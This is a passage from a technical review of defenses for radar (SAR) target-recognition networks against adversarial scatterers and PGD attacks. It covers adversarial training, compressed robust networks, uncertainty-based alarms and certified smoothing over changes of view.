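| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
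| None | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Training on scatterers raised accuracy by an average of 41 percentage points across the three scatterer attacks and hardly affected clean accuracy. The attacks were stronger in the test than in training. They improved 100 sets of scatterers for up to 90 steps, compared with one set for 20 steps during training.

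Accuracy still fell quickly with each additional scatterer, so an attacker could add more. The attacker could also use absorbers, or a reflector brighter than the vehicle's brightest point, which the training excluded. Against PGD, the network trained on scatterers did much worse than the ordinary one. PGD is a less realistic threat than a reflector because it needs access to the digital image, but the result shows that the protection is narrow.

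Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, also use adversarial training, but they aim to make robust networks small enough for satellites and other equipment with little computing power. They train a network on PGD examples in which each pixel can change by up to 8 grey levels. They then remove parts of the network that contribute little to its robustness relative to the computation they require, and store its weights with fewer bits. The compressed network runs on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits.

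On MSTAR, the three networks had 75% to 84% accuracy under PGD before compression and 73% to 82% afterwards. One of them became 18 times smaller and lost only 2.3 percentage points. On FUSAR-Ship, a collection of ship images, accuracy under PGD was only about 39% to 42% before compression. Clean accuracy was only 45% to 55%, so the networks had trouble with these ships even without an attack.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues define robustness as accuracy under PGD, so these figures don't show how the networks would handle a reflector. The PGD column in the table above suggests they might handle it badly. Changing every pixel of a 128-by-128 image by 8 grey levels gives a total change of 4.0, compared with 2.87 for an average simulated scatterer. But the scatterer concentrates its change in about 50 pixels, changing each by roughly 100 grey levels, and PGD training doesn't include such strong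 local changes. An attacker limited to small pixel changes could also run PGD for more than the test's 20 steps, or start it from several random points.

*ARMOR* may be more useful to certified defenses for its speed. One of its compressed networks classifies an MSTAR image in 0.29 milliseconds, not the 17 milliseconds assumed in the earlier calculations. At that speed, checking all pairs of 961 masks would take a little over two minutes instead of 2.2 hours. The 254 million predictions needed to combine PatchCleanser's check with noise would take about 20 hours instead of 50 days. These estimates assume that such a small network could also learn to recognise masked and noisy vehicles.

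### Alarms based on uncertainty

A warning that an image looks suspicious may be enough for an operator. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, built such an alarm from a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of the usual fixed value. The defense draws several sets of weights from these distributions, classifies the image with each set and averages the predictions.

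The alarm depends on how much these predictions disagree:

U = H(average prediction) − average of H(individual predictions).

H is the entropy, which is zero when a prediction puts all its probability on one label and highest when all labels are equally likely. If half of the draws give T-72 a probability of 1 and the other half give truck a probability of 1, each prediction has zero entropy but their average is an even split, so U is high. If every draw gives an even split, the predictions agree and U is zero. The idea is that an attacked image differs from the training images, so predictions for it should vary between draws.

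Ye and colleagues tested the alarm on MSTAR images with one to three scatterers on the vehicle. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it flagged 66% to 86% of attacked images, depending on the network and the number of scatterers. At 20%, it flagged 81% to 92%. For flagged images, the defense also highlights the pixels that most influenced the answer. When it highlighted 100 pixels, or 1.3% of the image, it located 69% to 94% of the scatterers.

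A 20% false alarm rate would be a serious burden if attacks were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain an attack and the alarm detects 90 of them. It would also flag 1,980 unattacked images, so only about 4% of its warnings would be correct.

The test also favored the defense. Ye and colleagues set the alarm threshold using examples of the same attack they then tried to detect, and they didn't test an attack designed to avoid the alarm. An attacker could search for scatterers that make all the draws give the same wrong label, which would keep U low. Certified detection would require a proof that no permitted set of scatterers can do this.

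### What a certificate for changes of view would need

A vote over transformed images can be certified if the transformation has suitable mathematical properties. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) introduced transformation-specific smoothing for changes such as brightness, blur and rotation. The defense transforms the image by random amounts and takes a vote over the results.

The simplest proof requires that applying the transformation twice is the same as applying it once with a different value:

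φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ).

Brightening an image by 10 grey levels and then by 20 is the same as brightening it by 30, if no pixel reaches the maximum. An attacker who brightens the image therefore only shifts the random brightness values the defense uses. The proof must cover a shift in one number instead of changes to 16,384 pixels.

This could help with the earlier problem of a reflector that dims the whole image to a quarter of its brightness. Multiplying every pixel by a factor e^k is a transformation of this kind, and k ≈ −1.39 gives a quarter of the brightness. If the defense draws k from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.45, and the winning label has a probability of 99.9%, the certificate covers this dimming. Most of the random factors would lie between about 0.4 and 2.5, which a classifier could plausibly learn to handle. But a joint proof would still need to cover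 the reflector's own bright spot, and rounding to whole grey levels would make the calculation inexact.

Rotating an image doesn't meet the condition exactly, because the computer has to interpolate between pixels. Two rotations by 15 degrees give a slightly different image from one rotation by 30. Li and colleagues solve this by applying Gaussian smoothing to the image at many sampled angles. They prove that the image at any angle in between differs from one of the samples by less than the certified radius. Their method certified 30.4% of ImageNet photographs against any rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

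A change in the radar's viewing direction is much harder to treat this way, because the new image is not a fixed function of the old one. An MSTAR image uses only 2.9 degrees of viewing angle, and a part of the tank that is dark over that range may be bright a few degrees further on. A view generator can fill in what is missing, and it becomes a fixed function if it always uses the same random numbers. But generating a view from a generated view would probably not give the same image as generating it directly, so the defender would need to prove how much the output can change between sampled angles, as with rotation.

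The number of samples might be manageable. In the earlier example, two echoes in one pixel went from reinforcing each other to cancelling within 2.2 degrees. If ten of the brightest pixels behave like this, the image can change by up to about 2.3 per degree. With a certified radius of 0.06, the defender would need a sample roughly every 0.05 degrees, or about 200 samples for a range of 10 degrees. However, this estimate covers only ten pixels in an idealised model, and it is difficult to prove a limit on how fast the image can change when a large neural network generates it.

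The resulting certificate would apply to the generator's views, which might differ from what a radar would record on its next pass. It would not cover reflectors, because adding a reflector is not a change of view. Certifying the accuracy that Brignac and colleagues report against scatterers would require proving how much a scatterer in the received image can alter the generated images.
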